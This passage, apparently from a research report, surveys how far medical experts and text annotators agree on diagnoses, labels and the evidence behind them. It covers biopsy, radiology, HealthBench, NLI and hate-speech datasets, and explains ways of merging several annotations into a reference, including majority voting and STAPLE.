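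Brain tumours on ultrasound are much harder to outline, because many of them fade gradually into healthy tissue. In *Confidence-Based Annotation Of Brain Tumours In Ultrasound*, Weld, Dixon and colleagues (2025) argue that such a tumour has no edge for annotators to find. This can lower Dice even when neither annotator has made a mistake. For example, if two annotators draw concentric circles with radii of 20 and 21 mm, Dice is 0.95. If the tumour fades out over 5 mm and the annotators stop at opposite ends of the fade, the radii are 20 and 25 mm and Dice is 0.78.

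Weld and colleagues also tested whether annotators disagree more where the image is blurred. They took images in which four specialists had already outlined the tumour, and annotated each one again with zones of high, medium and low confidence. The larger the share of the tumour marked with less than full confidence, the larger the share the four specialists tended to disagree about (correlation 0.80). The new annotations used one specialist's outline as a guide, so the comparison is not fully independent. Even so, it suggests that much of the disagreement came from ambiguity in the image.

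### Diagnoses from biopsies

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and researchers often treat their diagnosis as the truth when judging a scan. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) tested 115 US pathologists on 240 breast biopsies. Each pathologist read 60 of them, one slide per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 diagnoses. Three internationally known experts set the reference by diagnosing every case independently and then meeting to settle their differences.

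The biopsies fell into four categories, in order of severity: harmless tissue; *atypia*, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer; ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which cancer cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts; and invasive cancer. The table shows how often diagnoses matched the panel's final decision.

| Panel's final diagnosis | 115 pathologists | The three experts' own initial diagnoses |
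|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |
| All cases | 75% | 90% |

When the panel diagnosed atypia, 35 per cent of the pathologists' diagnoses were less serious and 17 per cent were more serious. The panel's experts were more likely to match its final diagnoses because they helped make them, but even they were unanimous at first on only 75 per cent of the cases. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. A match with the panel therefore shows agreement with respected colleagues, but does not establish that a diagnosis is correct.

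### The same pathologist, months later

In a later study of skin biopsies, *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), the researchers also measured intra-observer variability. They asked 187 pathologists to diagnose 240 moles and melanomas, in sets of 48. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same glass slides again, without knowing they had seen them before. The pathologists used ten diagnostic terms for the average lesion, so the researchers grouped the terms into five classes according to the treatment each would call for.

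| Class | Same pathologist, two readings | Two pathologists | Pathologist and expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% | 92% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% | 43% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% | 72% |
| All cases | 67% | 55% | 52% |

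The panel column groups lesions by the panel's diagnosis, while the other two group them by a pathologist's first reading. Average kappa was 0.57 between two readings by the same pathologist and 0.42 between readings by two different pathologists.

Two pathologists disagreed 45 per cent of the time, and one pathologist disagreed with their own earlier diagnosis 33 per cent of the time. Comparing pathologists with themselves instead of with a colleague therefore removes only about a quarter of the disagreement. A private convention, such as calling every doubtful mole moderately abnormal, should be fairly stable over time, so it cannot easily explain why people contradict themselves. Most of the disagreement here seems to come from uncertain cases, in which the same person could make either diagnosis.

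*Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier results in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies after several months repeated their original diagnosis for 92 per cent of invasive cancers and 84 per cent of DCIS, but for only 53 per cent of atypia.

Pathologists look far more consistent in other studies. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* reviews 24 studies that compared diagnoses from glass slides with diagnoses from digital images of the same tissue, usually by the same pathologist. The two diagnoses matched completely in 92 per cent of cases, and in 98.3 per cent when the reviewers ignored differences with no clinical importance. The skin study included many difficult lesions by design, which probably explains much of the gap.

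### Does disagreement come from the doctor or the case?

If a few unusually strict or lenient doctors caused most disagreements, a researcher could correct for their habits or leave those doctors out. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined whether they did. HealthBench tests AI models' written answers to health questions, and 186 physicians judged whether answers met written criteria, such as asking for missing information. They made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Two physicians judged most cases, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases.

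In the analysis, differences in physicians' general strictness account for 2.4 per cent of the variance in these judgements, and differences between criteria account for 15.8 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the remaining 81.8 per cent as case-level.

Because the statistical model has no separate term for the case, that remainder also includes differences in quality between answers, on which the physicians may all agree. It therefore doesn't measure the share of disagreement that the case causes.

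The paper's other figures allow a rough separation. For yes-or-no judgements, the variance among physicians judging the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree. Pairs disagreed about 22 per cent of the time, so this variance is about 0.11, or 61 per cent of the total of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4 per cent due to differences in general strictness leaves nearly 60 per cent, which comes from particular physicians' reactions to particular cases and from inconsistency within the same physician. The data cannot separate these two sources because nobody judged the same case twice.

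Neither the doctor nor the case alone explains the disagreement. Physicians who are about equally strict overall still disagree about individual cases, and which of them is stricter varies from case to case. Removing the judgements of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The breast study supports the same conclusion. Pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel 72 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for those who saw at least 20. That difference is much smaller than the difference in agreement between atypia and invasive cancer. But individual habits may matter more when people mark evidence, because a reader who prefers generous outlines will tend to draw them on every image. For example, one of the two human rights lawyers highlighted much more text than the other.

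### What makes a case hard to agree on?

The best predictor of disagreement in these studies is whether a case lies close to the border between two categories. Tissue changes gradually from harmless to cancerous, but pathologists have to choose a category, so they agree most at the two ends. They often recognise borderline cases. In the breast study, they matched the panel on 81 per cent of the cases they rated as easier and 62 per cent of those they rated as harder.

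Radiologists also disagree more about small lesions. When at least one LIDC-IDRI radiologist judged a lesion to be a nodule of 3 mm or more, all four called it a nodule of some size 58 per cent of the time. When none of them judged it that large, the counts imply that all four marked it only about 22 per cent of the time. Part of this difference comes from the instructions, which told radiologists to skip very small nodules that were clearly benign. They could therefore also disagree about which nodules to skip.

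The rarity of a category affects kappa more than it affects how often experts agree. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope for use during breast surgery, two pathologists agreed on whether tumour was present in 97.3 per cent of 146 evaluations, with a kappa of 0.942. They agreed on whether the specimen was suitable for assessment 98.6 per cent of the time, but very few specimens were unsuitable and kappa was only 0.651.

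Physicians also disagree more when information is missing. A separate group of physicians had classified some of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Disagreement was 28.0 per cent when a question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4 per cent when the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, and 13.2 per cent when there was no uncertainty. The lack of a settled answer may add little disagreement because physicians can agree that a good answer should admit the doubt. These classifications explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, but the effect of missing context is consistent with the Cambridge study, where radiologists often differed because they did not have the patient's history.

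Shared training probably reduces disagreement on borderline cases. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* compares earlier studies of borderline breast lesions. In one, the pathologists did not all agree on any of the lesions. In another, the pathologists all agreed on 58 per cent of the lesions after the organisers had taught them the same criteria. The studies used different lesions and different pathologists, so training may explain only part of the difference.

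Breast density is a less obvious predictor of disagreement. In the 2015 breast study, agreement with the panel fell from 81 per cent for women with the least dense breasts on a mammogram to 70 per cent for those with the densest. Elmore and colleagues doubt that the extra fibrous tissue itself makes a slide harder to read, and suggest that dense breasts may also contain more of the cell growth that pathologists find difficult to classify.

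### Why an agreement figure does not carry over

The skin study shows how much the choice of cases can affect measured agreement. Pathologists matched the expert panel on 52 per cent of readings, but only 10 per cent of the lesions in the test were in the harmless class I, compared with about 83 per cent in ordinary practice. When Elmore and colleagues reweighted the same pathologists' results to match ordinary practice, they estimated that a panel would confirm 82.8 per cent of diagnoses.

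Measured agreement also depends on which statistic is used, even for the same readings. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells that carried a particular protein in 199 lung cancers, and the researchers sorted the estimates into categories with limits at 1 and 50 per cent. All three estimates fell in the same category in 62 per cent of cases, any two pathologists agreed 75 per cent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.61. The pathologists' estimates differed by only 8 percentage points on average, but even a small difference can put estimates near a limit into different categories.

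Measured agreement can vary widely even for a single task. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* cites a review of 12 studies in which pathologists graded DCIS or features that contribute to the grade. Kappa ranged from 0.23 to 0.78, although the studies were not directly comparable.

Researchers therefore cannot take a general level of expert agreement from another study. A kappa of 0.62 for whether an effusion is present does not measure how closely two radiologists would outline it, and a Dice score of 0.90 for liver tumours does not predict how well they would agree on a faint haze at the base of the lung. To interpret an explanation's score, researchers need to know how well experts agree on the same cases, under the same instructions and by the same measure.

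## Do experts who agree on the diagnosis agree on the evidence for it?

Annotators usually agree less on the reason for a label than on the label itself, and less still on the exact location of the evidence. Two radiologists who both diagnose a pleural effusion have each chosen one of two answers. To mark the evidence, they also have to decide which signs count, what to call them and where each one ends, so they have many more ways to differ. The drop in agreement varies a lot, however, and in one collection of hateful posts, annotators agreed slightly more on the evidence than on the label.

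### Prostate cancer: grade, feature and pixel

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how far the tissue has lost the structure of normal glands. In Gleason pattern 3 the tumour still forms separate glands, in pattern 4 the glands are fused or poorly formed, and in pattern 5 hardly any are left. For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) asked pathologists to mark the features behind these grades on 1,015 images of small tissue samples. Fifty-four pathologists from ten countries took part, most of whom annotated features, and each image was annotated by three of them. The researchers used the annotations to train an AI model called GleasonXAI.

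For every area they marked, the pathologists chose a detailed description from a list. Each description belongs to a broader feature, such as poorly formed glands, and each feature belongs to one Gleason pattern. Mittmann and colleagues call the features "explanations" and the descriptions "sub-explanations", but this report calls both annotations.

| Level | Fleiss' kappa for presence in an image (range across groups of three) | Pixels with a unique majority | Pixels on which all three agree | Chance that two pathologists agree on a pixel |
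|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleason pattern | 0.23 to 1.00 | 97.5% | 61% | 73% |
| Feature | −0.05 to 0.86 | 86.4% | 45% | 59% |
| Detailed description | −0.22 to 0.85 | 67.8% | 30% | 43% |

The pixel figures exclude the slide's blank background. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures. For features, all three pathologists agree on 45 per cent of pixels and exactly two agree on 41 per cent. When exactly two agree, only one of the three possible pairs matches, so the chance that a randomly chosen pair agrees on a pixel is 45 + 41/3, or about 59 per cent.

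The kappa ranges are too wide to show much more than a general decline. Each group of three saw only some of the images, and a few disagreements about a rare feature can bring its kappa close to zero. The pixel figures are easier to compare, although the share with a unique majority makes agreement look stronger than it is, since it requires only two votes out of three.

Some of the fall in agreement is inevitable. Two pathologists who choose the same detailed description have also chosen the same feature and the same pattern, so agreement on pixels can never rise as the categories get finer. The pixel figures are also not corrected for chance agreement, which falls as the list of categories gets longer. When two pathologists matched on the pattern, they also matched on the feature about 80 per cent of the time and on the detailed description about 58 per cent of the time. These shares overstate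 the agreement, because tissue that neither pathologist marked is treated as benign at all three levels and always counts as a match.

Some features are much easier to agree on than others. Kappa averaged 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but only 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single tumour cells. When one pathologist found poorly formed glands somewhere in an image, at least one of the other two also found them in that image in 76 per cent of cases.

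The pathologists agreed less on location. For the four features that covered the fewest pixels, 88 to 95 per cent of the marked pixels were marked by only one pathologist. As noted earlier, kappa can be low for rare findings even when annotators mostly agree, but that cannot explain this result, because these percentages leave out the pixels that nobody marked.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the pathologists drew their annotations. Sometimes all three put the same pixel in different categories. In 65 per cent of these cases, one had left it as benign, and the other two had usually chosen different features of the same Gleason pattern. Mittmann and colleagues attribute some of this to differences in where people place the edge of a region.

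The format of the data also creates disagreement. Comedonecrosis, for example, is dead tissue in the middle of a group of tumour cells. Of the pixels that someone labelled as comedonecrosis, 55 per cent also had the label "solid groups of tumor cells" from at least one annotator. Both labels can be correct for the same pixel, but each annotator's final map holds only one label per pixel, so two compatible observations count as a disagreement.

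### The pathologists already knew the grade

Mittmann and colleagues showed the annotators each image with outlines of the areas to explain and the grade that other pathologists had already given the sample. Annotators who disagreed with the grade could choose a feature that belonged to a different pattern, and some did, mostly at the borders between patterns 3 and 4 and between 4 and 5.

Showing pathologists the earlier graders' choice probably raised agreement on the pattern. If one pathologist would have graded an area as pattern 3 and another as pattern 4, both may accept 4 when they see that earlier graders chose it. The 73 per cent in the table therefore does not measure how often pathologists independently reach the same grade.

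The measured agreement on the evidence is probably too high as well, because the grade shortened the list of likely features and the outlines limited where the pathologists would mark them. Both figures are inflated by unknown amounts, so the gap in agreement between independent diagnoses and independently marked evidence could be larger or smaller than the gap in the table.

The design is better suited to the narrower question of whether experts who have mostly accepted a diagnosis choose the same evidence for it. Researchers are in a similar position when they take a model's prediction as correct and score only its explanation. Here, pathologists who saw the same grade and outlines still differed considerably.

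### What is in the highlighted region?

The pathologists in the prostate study worked from a shared list of descriptions. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues, 2022) let radiologists use their own words and pointed them to the location first. Thirty-six radiologists looked at one slice from each of 20 chest CT scans, half from patients with cancer. Each slice was shown beside a saliency map of an AI model's decision. The radiologists drew rectangles around the areas they considered relevant and described what was there. The researchers then grouped nearby rectangles into 41 areas.

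Only 5 of the 41 areas (12 per cent) received the same main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", from every radiologist who annotated them. The 1,009 annotations average about 25 per area, and with that many radiologists the figure can be low even if most of them agree. If each of 25 radiologists independently had a 92 per cent chance of giving the usual label, all of them would do so only about 12 per cent of the time.

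The radiologists did not agree nearly that well. Their average agreement rate was between 50 and 72 per cent, depending on whether the patient had cancer and whether the AI had classified the case correctly. Gandomkar and colleagues found the highest agreement, which was almost perfect, for six areas of normal anatomy: five showed vessels and one showed the diaphragm or a rib.

Two features of the study probably lowered agreement. First, the radiologists could not scroll to neighbouring slices, which is how they normally tell a small nodule from a blood vessel that passes straight through the slice. Second, they described what they saw in their own words, so if a radiologist didn't mention a feature, it is hard to tell whether they disagreed that it was there or just left it out. For nodules in the patients with cancer, only 11 per cent of annotations mentioned spikes at the edge or satellite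 lesions, and only 10 per cent called the nodule irregular or ill-defined.

The study cannot show how much less radiologists agree on the evidence than on the diagnosis, because they knew the AI's decision and did not first make independent diagnoses. But it reveals a weakness in scores based on location. If one radiologist draws a rectangle around a spot because it looks like a nodule, and another draws the same rectangle but calls the spot a vessel, the rectangles have an IoU of 1. A saliency map that highlights the spot would match both rectangles, although the radiologists disagree about what the evidence is.

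### Different reasons for the same label

Text allows a more direct comparison, because annotators can state their reasons. Most of this research concerns *natural language inference*, in which people read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

*LiTEx* (2025) sorts the reasons annotators give for their labels into eight categories. Six rely on the text alone. For example, an annotator may point out that two words mean the same thing or that the first sentence never mentions something. The other two rely on knowledge of the world. It applies these categories to 1,002 sentence pairs for which three people had each explained the same label. For 61 per cent of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one category. The share was 78 per cent for entailment, 57 per cent for contradiction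 and 48 per cent for neutral. Two coders who sorted a separate set of explanations reached a kappa of 0.86, so careless sorting probably explains little of this variety.

Highlighted words do not always reveal these differences. In one example from *LiTEx*, two annotators highlight "sweatshirt" and "tank top" to justify the same label. One explains that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody would wear a tank top in Alaska, yet token F1 between their highlights is perfect. People also sometimes highlight different words but give essentially the same explanation. Token F1 can therefore be too high or too low as a measure of agreement on reasons.

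These annotators had received the label in advance, like the pathologists in the prostate study. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) introduced the LiveNLI dataset, in which people chose a label, highlighted words and wrote an explanation at the same time. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the LiTEx categories to LiveNLI and a similar dataset called VariErr, and compared the reasons four annotators gave in each.

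| Labels from the four annotators | Pairs giving the same kind of reason, VariErr | Pairs giving the same kind of reason, LiveNLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 76% | 62% |
| Three and one | 60% | 56% |
| Two and two | 56% | 60% |
| Two, one and one | 50% | 54% |

In LiveNLI, annotators who all chose the same label gave the same kind of reason only slightly more often than annotators who were split across all three labels. Agreement on the label and agreement on the reason are more closely linked in VariErr, but about a quarter of the pairs still differed in the kind of reason when the label was unanimous. Earlier annotators had disagreed on most of the LiveNLI items, which may explain part of the difference between the datasets.

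One item in both datasets shows how the two kinds of disagreement can mix. Its first sentence describes an author who began with hunches about management, and its second says the hunches were unrealistic. Four of the eight annotators answered "neutral" because the first sentence does not say whether the hunches were realistic. Three answered "contradiction" because an author with evidence or knowledge of the subject would probably have realistic hunches. The eighth also answered "contradiction", but because the first sentence never calls the hunches unrealistic, which is the reason the first four gave for "neutral". This annotator seems to have read the text as those four did but understood "contradiction" differently, which is a difference of convention.

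Hong and colleagues also found that people who gave the same reason agreed on the label more often than people who gave the same label agreed on the reason. They conclude that reasons are the main source of variation. The categories partly explain this result, since an annotator who points out that something is missing from the text will nearly always answer "neutral", while each label is compatible with several reasons.

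Annotators also differ in the kinds of reasons they prefer, much as some radiologists may prefer to draw larger outlines. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54 per cent of explanations, and another did so in 16 per cent, on largely the same items. Replacing one annotator with the other would change the reference explanations even if every label stayed the same.

Annotators who explain a label differently may still find each other's explanations equally good, and none of these figures shows otherwise. But a model that gives one annotator's explanation will score lower if the reference leaves it out, as also happens when rationales are not exhaustive.

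The same person can also change reasons without changing the label. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked five annotators to judge each item twice, first with a caption and then with the photograph it described. They examined 850 pairs of explanations from items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. Among the pairs where the label stayed the same and the reasons were clear enough to compare, annotators kept the reason in 234 and changed it in 157 (40 per cent). A photograph offers evidence that a caption lacks, so this is not ordinary intra-observer variability. But it does suggest that the evidence an expert marks in a written radiology report, for example, may not be the evidence the same expert would choose in the image.

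### Hate speech, where the words can be easier than the label

The HateXplain dataset reverses the usual pattern. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority considered a post hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted the words that justified the label. HateBRXplain is a similar dataset of about 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts labelled as offensive or not offensive. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agreement figures for both datasets.

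| Dataset | Krippendorff's alpha, labels | Krippendorff's alpha, rationales | Word-level IoU between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| HateBRXplain | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The experts in Brazil agreed less on the words than on the label, as one would expect. In HateXplain, the crowdworkers agreed slightly more on the words. The difference of 0.07 is small, and the two alphas measure different things, since one is for whole posts and the other for single words. But there are good reasons why the usual drop in agreement from label to words might not occur in HateXplain.

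Labels can be hard to separate. In an example from Muscato and colleagues, a post insults supporters of illegal immigration and Islamic refugees. Two annotators call it hateful and the third calls it offensive. The third highlights eight words, including five of the six that one of the others highlighted (IoU 0.56). These two largely agree on what is objectionable in the post but disagree about whether to label it hateful or offensive.

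*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 posts for which a model's answer differed from the HateXplain label. They judged 335 of the labels to be problematic, and one recurring fault was an inconsistent border between hateful and offensive posts. The review covered only these posts, so the result is not an error rate for the whole dataset.

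The way Mathew and colleagues collected the rationales also favoured agreement on the words. Nobody highlighted anything in posts that the majority considered normal. For the other posts, annotators had to justify the majority's label even if it was not their own, and they were not always the people who had labelled the post. Many of the posts also contain obvious slurs. Three of the words that annotators often highlighted appear in 30 per cent of the hateful posts, and another three appear in 47 per cent of the offensive ones.

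Even with an alpha of 0.49, the highlights did not match closely. On average, two annotators both highlighted only about a third of the words that either of them highlighted (an IoU of 0.35).

### When label agreement stands in for evidence agreement

Some papers give the agreement on HateXplain rationales as 0.46 instead of 0.49, apparently by mistake. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, scored a new explanation method and thirteen baselines against human rationales, and cited an alpha of 0.46 from Mathew and colleagues as evidence that the HateXplain rationales were reliable. But Mathew and colleagues give that figure directly after describing the vote on the labels, and they compare it with agreement in other hate speech datasets, including one that their own overview lists as having no rationales. The 0.46 must therefore describe agreement on the labels. Muscato and colleagues'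 value for the labels is 0.42, and the difference may come from the choice of posts or distance metric.

The mix-up does little harm here because the two kinds of agreement are close, but it would matter more elsewhere. In HateBRXplain, alpha is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the rationales, so label agreement would make the rationales look more reliable than they are. In the prostate study, two pathologists match on 73 per cent of pixels for the Gleason pattern and 59 per cent for the features. If a model that names features were judged against the 73 per cent, its explanations might fall short and still agree with a pathologist as well as another pathologist does.

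Agreement on the label can be higher or lower than agreement on the evidence, so researchers cannot estimate agreement on the evidence by subtracting a fixed amount from agreement on the label. They need to measure agreement on the same kind of evidence that the explanation provides. When annotators highlight words, it helps to ask them for a short reason too, since they can highlight the same words for different reasons.

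Keeping only the cases with a unanimous diagnosis does not avoid the problem either. In VariErr, 44 per cent of the items had a unanimous label. If a researcher kept only those items, two annotators would still give different kinds of reason about a quarter of the time.

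## How can several annotations be combined into one reference?

Most scores compare an explanation with a single region or set of words, so researchers with several annotations must choose one or merge them. Each way of merging treats some disagreements as errors and preserves others, and the choice can change which explanation method scores best.

Suppose the effusion example has a third radiologist, C. A outlined 40 squares. B outlined the same 40 and another 40, of which 25 lay over the heart, 12 showed faint haze and 3 were included by mistake. C left out the heart, as A did, but took the haze for fluid, as B did, and so outlined A's 40 squares and the 12 with haze, 52 in total.

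### Choosing one expert or counting marks

The simplest reference is one expert's annotation, such as the boxes a single radiologist drew for ChestX-ray14. Using it assumes that the expert's conventions and judgements are the right standard. Any slips the expert made remain, and the reference doesn't show which parts another expert would dispute.

A *union* keeps everything that anyone marked, which is 80 squares here. Using it assumes that people rarely mark something without good reason and that most gaps are oversights. This is plausible when annotators highlight only enough words to justify a label, since a word that one of them skipped may still be good evidence. But the union also includes B's 3 stray squares, and it grows as readers are added. If five readers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of marking a particular irrelevant pixel, the union will include that pixel 23 per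 cent of the time.

An *intersection* keeps only what everyone marked, which is 40 squares. It treats every missing mark as a rejection, so one person's oversight can remove good evidence. If five readers each independently have an 80 per cent chance of marking a relevant pixel, all five will mark it only 33 per cent of the time. Sometimes the intersection is empty. *Consensus Based Medical Image Segmentation Using Semi-Supervised Learning And Graph Cuts* (Mahapatra, 2016) shows a scan of a patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, on which two experts outlined diseased areas that do not overlap, so every explanation would score zero against their intersection.

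A *majority vote* keeps what more than half of the readers marked. It assumes that the readers are equally good and make their mistakes independently. If three readers are each right about a pixel 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single reader.

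In the example, the majority vote gives 52 squares. It removes B's slips, which is the kind of error it handles best. It also removes the part over the heart, but only because two of these three radiologists happen to leave it out, and a different third radiologist could have changed that result. It marks the haze as definite fluid, with no sign that A disagreed. Because the three outlines are nested, the intersection is identical to A's outline, the majority vote to C's and the union to B's.

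Hamzaoui, Montagne and colleagues point out in *Morphologically-Aware Consensus Computation via Heuristics-based IterATive Optimization (MACCHIatO)* (2023) that voting treats each pixel separately, so the result can have isolated pixels or ragged edges that no reader drew. Ties are another problem. With two readers, requiring "more than half" of the votes gives the intersection of their annotations, while "at least half" gives the union, so a small difference in the code can produce a very different reference. With more than two categories, there may be no winner. Mittmann and colleagues had to leave 13.6 per cent of the tissue pixels out of their majority labels for prostate cancer features.

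Hamzaoui and colleagues propose merging whole regions instead. Their method looks for the region with the smallest sum of squared distances to the readers' outlines, where the distance can be 1 − IoU. For A and B alone, the best region has about 57 squares and an IoU of 0.71 with each outline. It contains A's 40 squares and 17 of B's extra ones. Any 17 give the same distance, so the method chooses pixels by how far they lie from the outlines. This compromise makes sense if one reader just draws a wider margin than the other, but less sense if they disagree about whether to include the heart, because including only part of that area is wrong under either convention.

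### Settling disagreements by discussion

Annotators can also meet and agree on a reference, or a senior colleague can settle their disagreements, which is called *adjudication*. Unlike a calculation, discussion lets annotators ask one another why they drew a line where they did, so they can correct mistakes and agree on shared conventions.

Resolving disagreements by discussion relies on the better argument prevailing over the more senior or more persistent person. It also tends to hide real ambiguity. A, B and C have to agree on how to treat the haze, and the final outline looks the same whether they were all persuaded or one of them gave in. Likewise, the breast biopsy panel's final diagnoses do not show which cases, a quarter of the total, its experts initially disagreed on.

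Adjudication by one person also makes the reference depend on a single expert's conventions in all the cases where experts disagree.

### Estimating the readers' reliability

If some annotators are more accurate than others, their annotations should count for more. But researchers need the correct answers to measure accuracy, and they have only the annotations.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used medical records to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patients' true answers, by estimating the answers and the error rates together. Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, introduced a similar method for outlines that treats each pixel as a separate case.

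STAPLE describes each reader by two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the reader marks a pixel that truly belongs to the region, and *specificity* is the probability that the reader leaves a pixel blank when it does not belong. The calculation has four steps:

1. Guess the truth, for example by giving each pixel a probability equal to the share of readers who marked it.
2. Use the guess to estimate each reader's sensitivity and specificity.
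3. Use those estimates to recalculate each pixel's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing, then keep the pixels whose probability is above a cut-off, often 0.5.

In step 2, uncertain pixels count partially. Suppose four pixels have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, and a reader marked the first three. The reader's sensitivity is the sum of the probabilities for the marked pixels divided by the sum for all four, or 2.0/2.5 = 0.8. Specificity is the same calculation for the unmarked pixels, using the probabilities that pixels do not belong.

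Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

probability = wL / (wL + (1 − w)M)

Here w is the *prior*, the probability that a pixel belongs to the region before anyone looks at the marks. L is the probability of this combination of marks if the pixel belongs to the region, and M is the probability of the same combination if it does not.

For example, suppose that only reader 1 of three marked a pixel, and that the pixel's prior probability of belonging to the region is 0.1. Reader 1 has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, and the other two each have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. If the pixel belongs to the region, reader 1 marks it with probability 0.9 and each of the others misses it with probability 0.3, so L = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it does not belong, reader 1 marks it with probability 0.01 and each of the others leaves it blank with probability 0.9, so M = 0.01 × 0.9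 × 0.9 = 0.0081. The pixel's probability of belonging is then (0.1 × 0.081)/(0.1 × 0.081 + 0.9 × 0.0081), or about 0.53, so it goes into the reference even though two of the three readers left it out.

Hamzaoui and colleagues rewrite this calculation as a weighted vote on a logarithmic scale. Reader 1's mark adds ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5, each of the two blanks subtracts 1.1, and the prior subtracts 2.2. The total is about 0.1, just above the zero that corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Reader 1's mark counts for so much because reader 1 almost never marks background. If reader 1's specificity were 0.98 instead of 0.99, the probability would fall to 0.36 and the result would match the other two readers.

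The result also depends on the cut-off. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* uses 0.95, and *Automated hippocampal segmentation algorithms evaluated in stroke patients* uses 0.999. Neither cut-off would keep this pixel. The description "a STAPLE reference" is therefore incomplete without the cut-off.

### How STAPLE can go wrong

The multiplication in L and M is valid only if readers make their errors independently. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) notes that people trained at the same institution may share biases, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose two colleagues have learned to include the part of an effusion that overlaps the heart in their outlines, and a third reader trained elsewhere has not. STAPLE may produce the larger outline and give the third reader a low sensitivity. If that sensitivity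 is 0.5 instead of 0.9, and specificity is 0.99, each pixel the reader leaves blank subtracts only 0.7 from the vote instead of 2.3. A legitimate difference in convention then reduces the reader's influence on every other pixel too.

The same thing can happen when an image is ambiguous. The model allows for only one true outline, so it treats any other outline as an error, even if many good radiologists would draw it.

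STAPLE also needs enough readers. With two, either reader is equally likely to be the one who is wrong when they disagree. He concludes that at least three independent readers are necessary unless researchers have strong outside information. Yet *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* describes evaluating models against a STAPLE reference made from two radiologists' boxes on chest X-rays.

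Even with five readers, STAPLE can stop at a poor solution, because each repetition only improves on the last and doesn't search for the best possible answer. Van Leemput and Sabuncu (2014), in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth*, tested it on ten brain structures, using outlines that software had transferred from other people's scans as the "readers". In a version that ignored the pixels on which everyone agreed, STAPLE missed the best solution in 55 per cent of cases with five readers. With 15 or 37 readers, the mathematically best solution would have swapped the structure with the background in more than 20 per cent of cases, and STAPLE gave sensible outlines there only because it had stopped at a worse solution. Adding the assumption that readers usually do better than chance prevented the swap.

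The amount of empty background also affects the result. Suppose the region in the three-reader example fills 100 of 1,000 pixels, so that reader 1 has wrongly marked 9 of the 900 background pixels and each of the others has wrongly marked 90. Adding a blank border of 9,000 pixels leaves the marks unchanged but raises the specificities to 0.999 for reader 1 and 0.991 for the others. The probability of the pixel that only reader 1 marked then rises from 0.53 to 0.91. If the researchers also reduce the prior to 0.01, to match the region's smaller share of the image, the probability drops to 0.48 and the reference no longer includes the pixel. Hamzaoui and colleagues show that some versions of STAPLE approach the union as the background grows, and they advise researchers to report the size of the area they used.

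Van Leemput and Sabuncu found this tendency in practice. When they ran the original STAPLE algorithm on whole images with five readers, the result was almost exactly the region that at least two readers had marked. About three marks were enough with 15 readers, and five or six with 37. The algorithm worked like a vote with a low threshold, and it hardly mattered which readers had made the marks.

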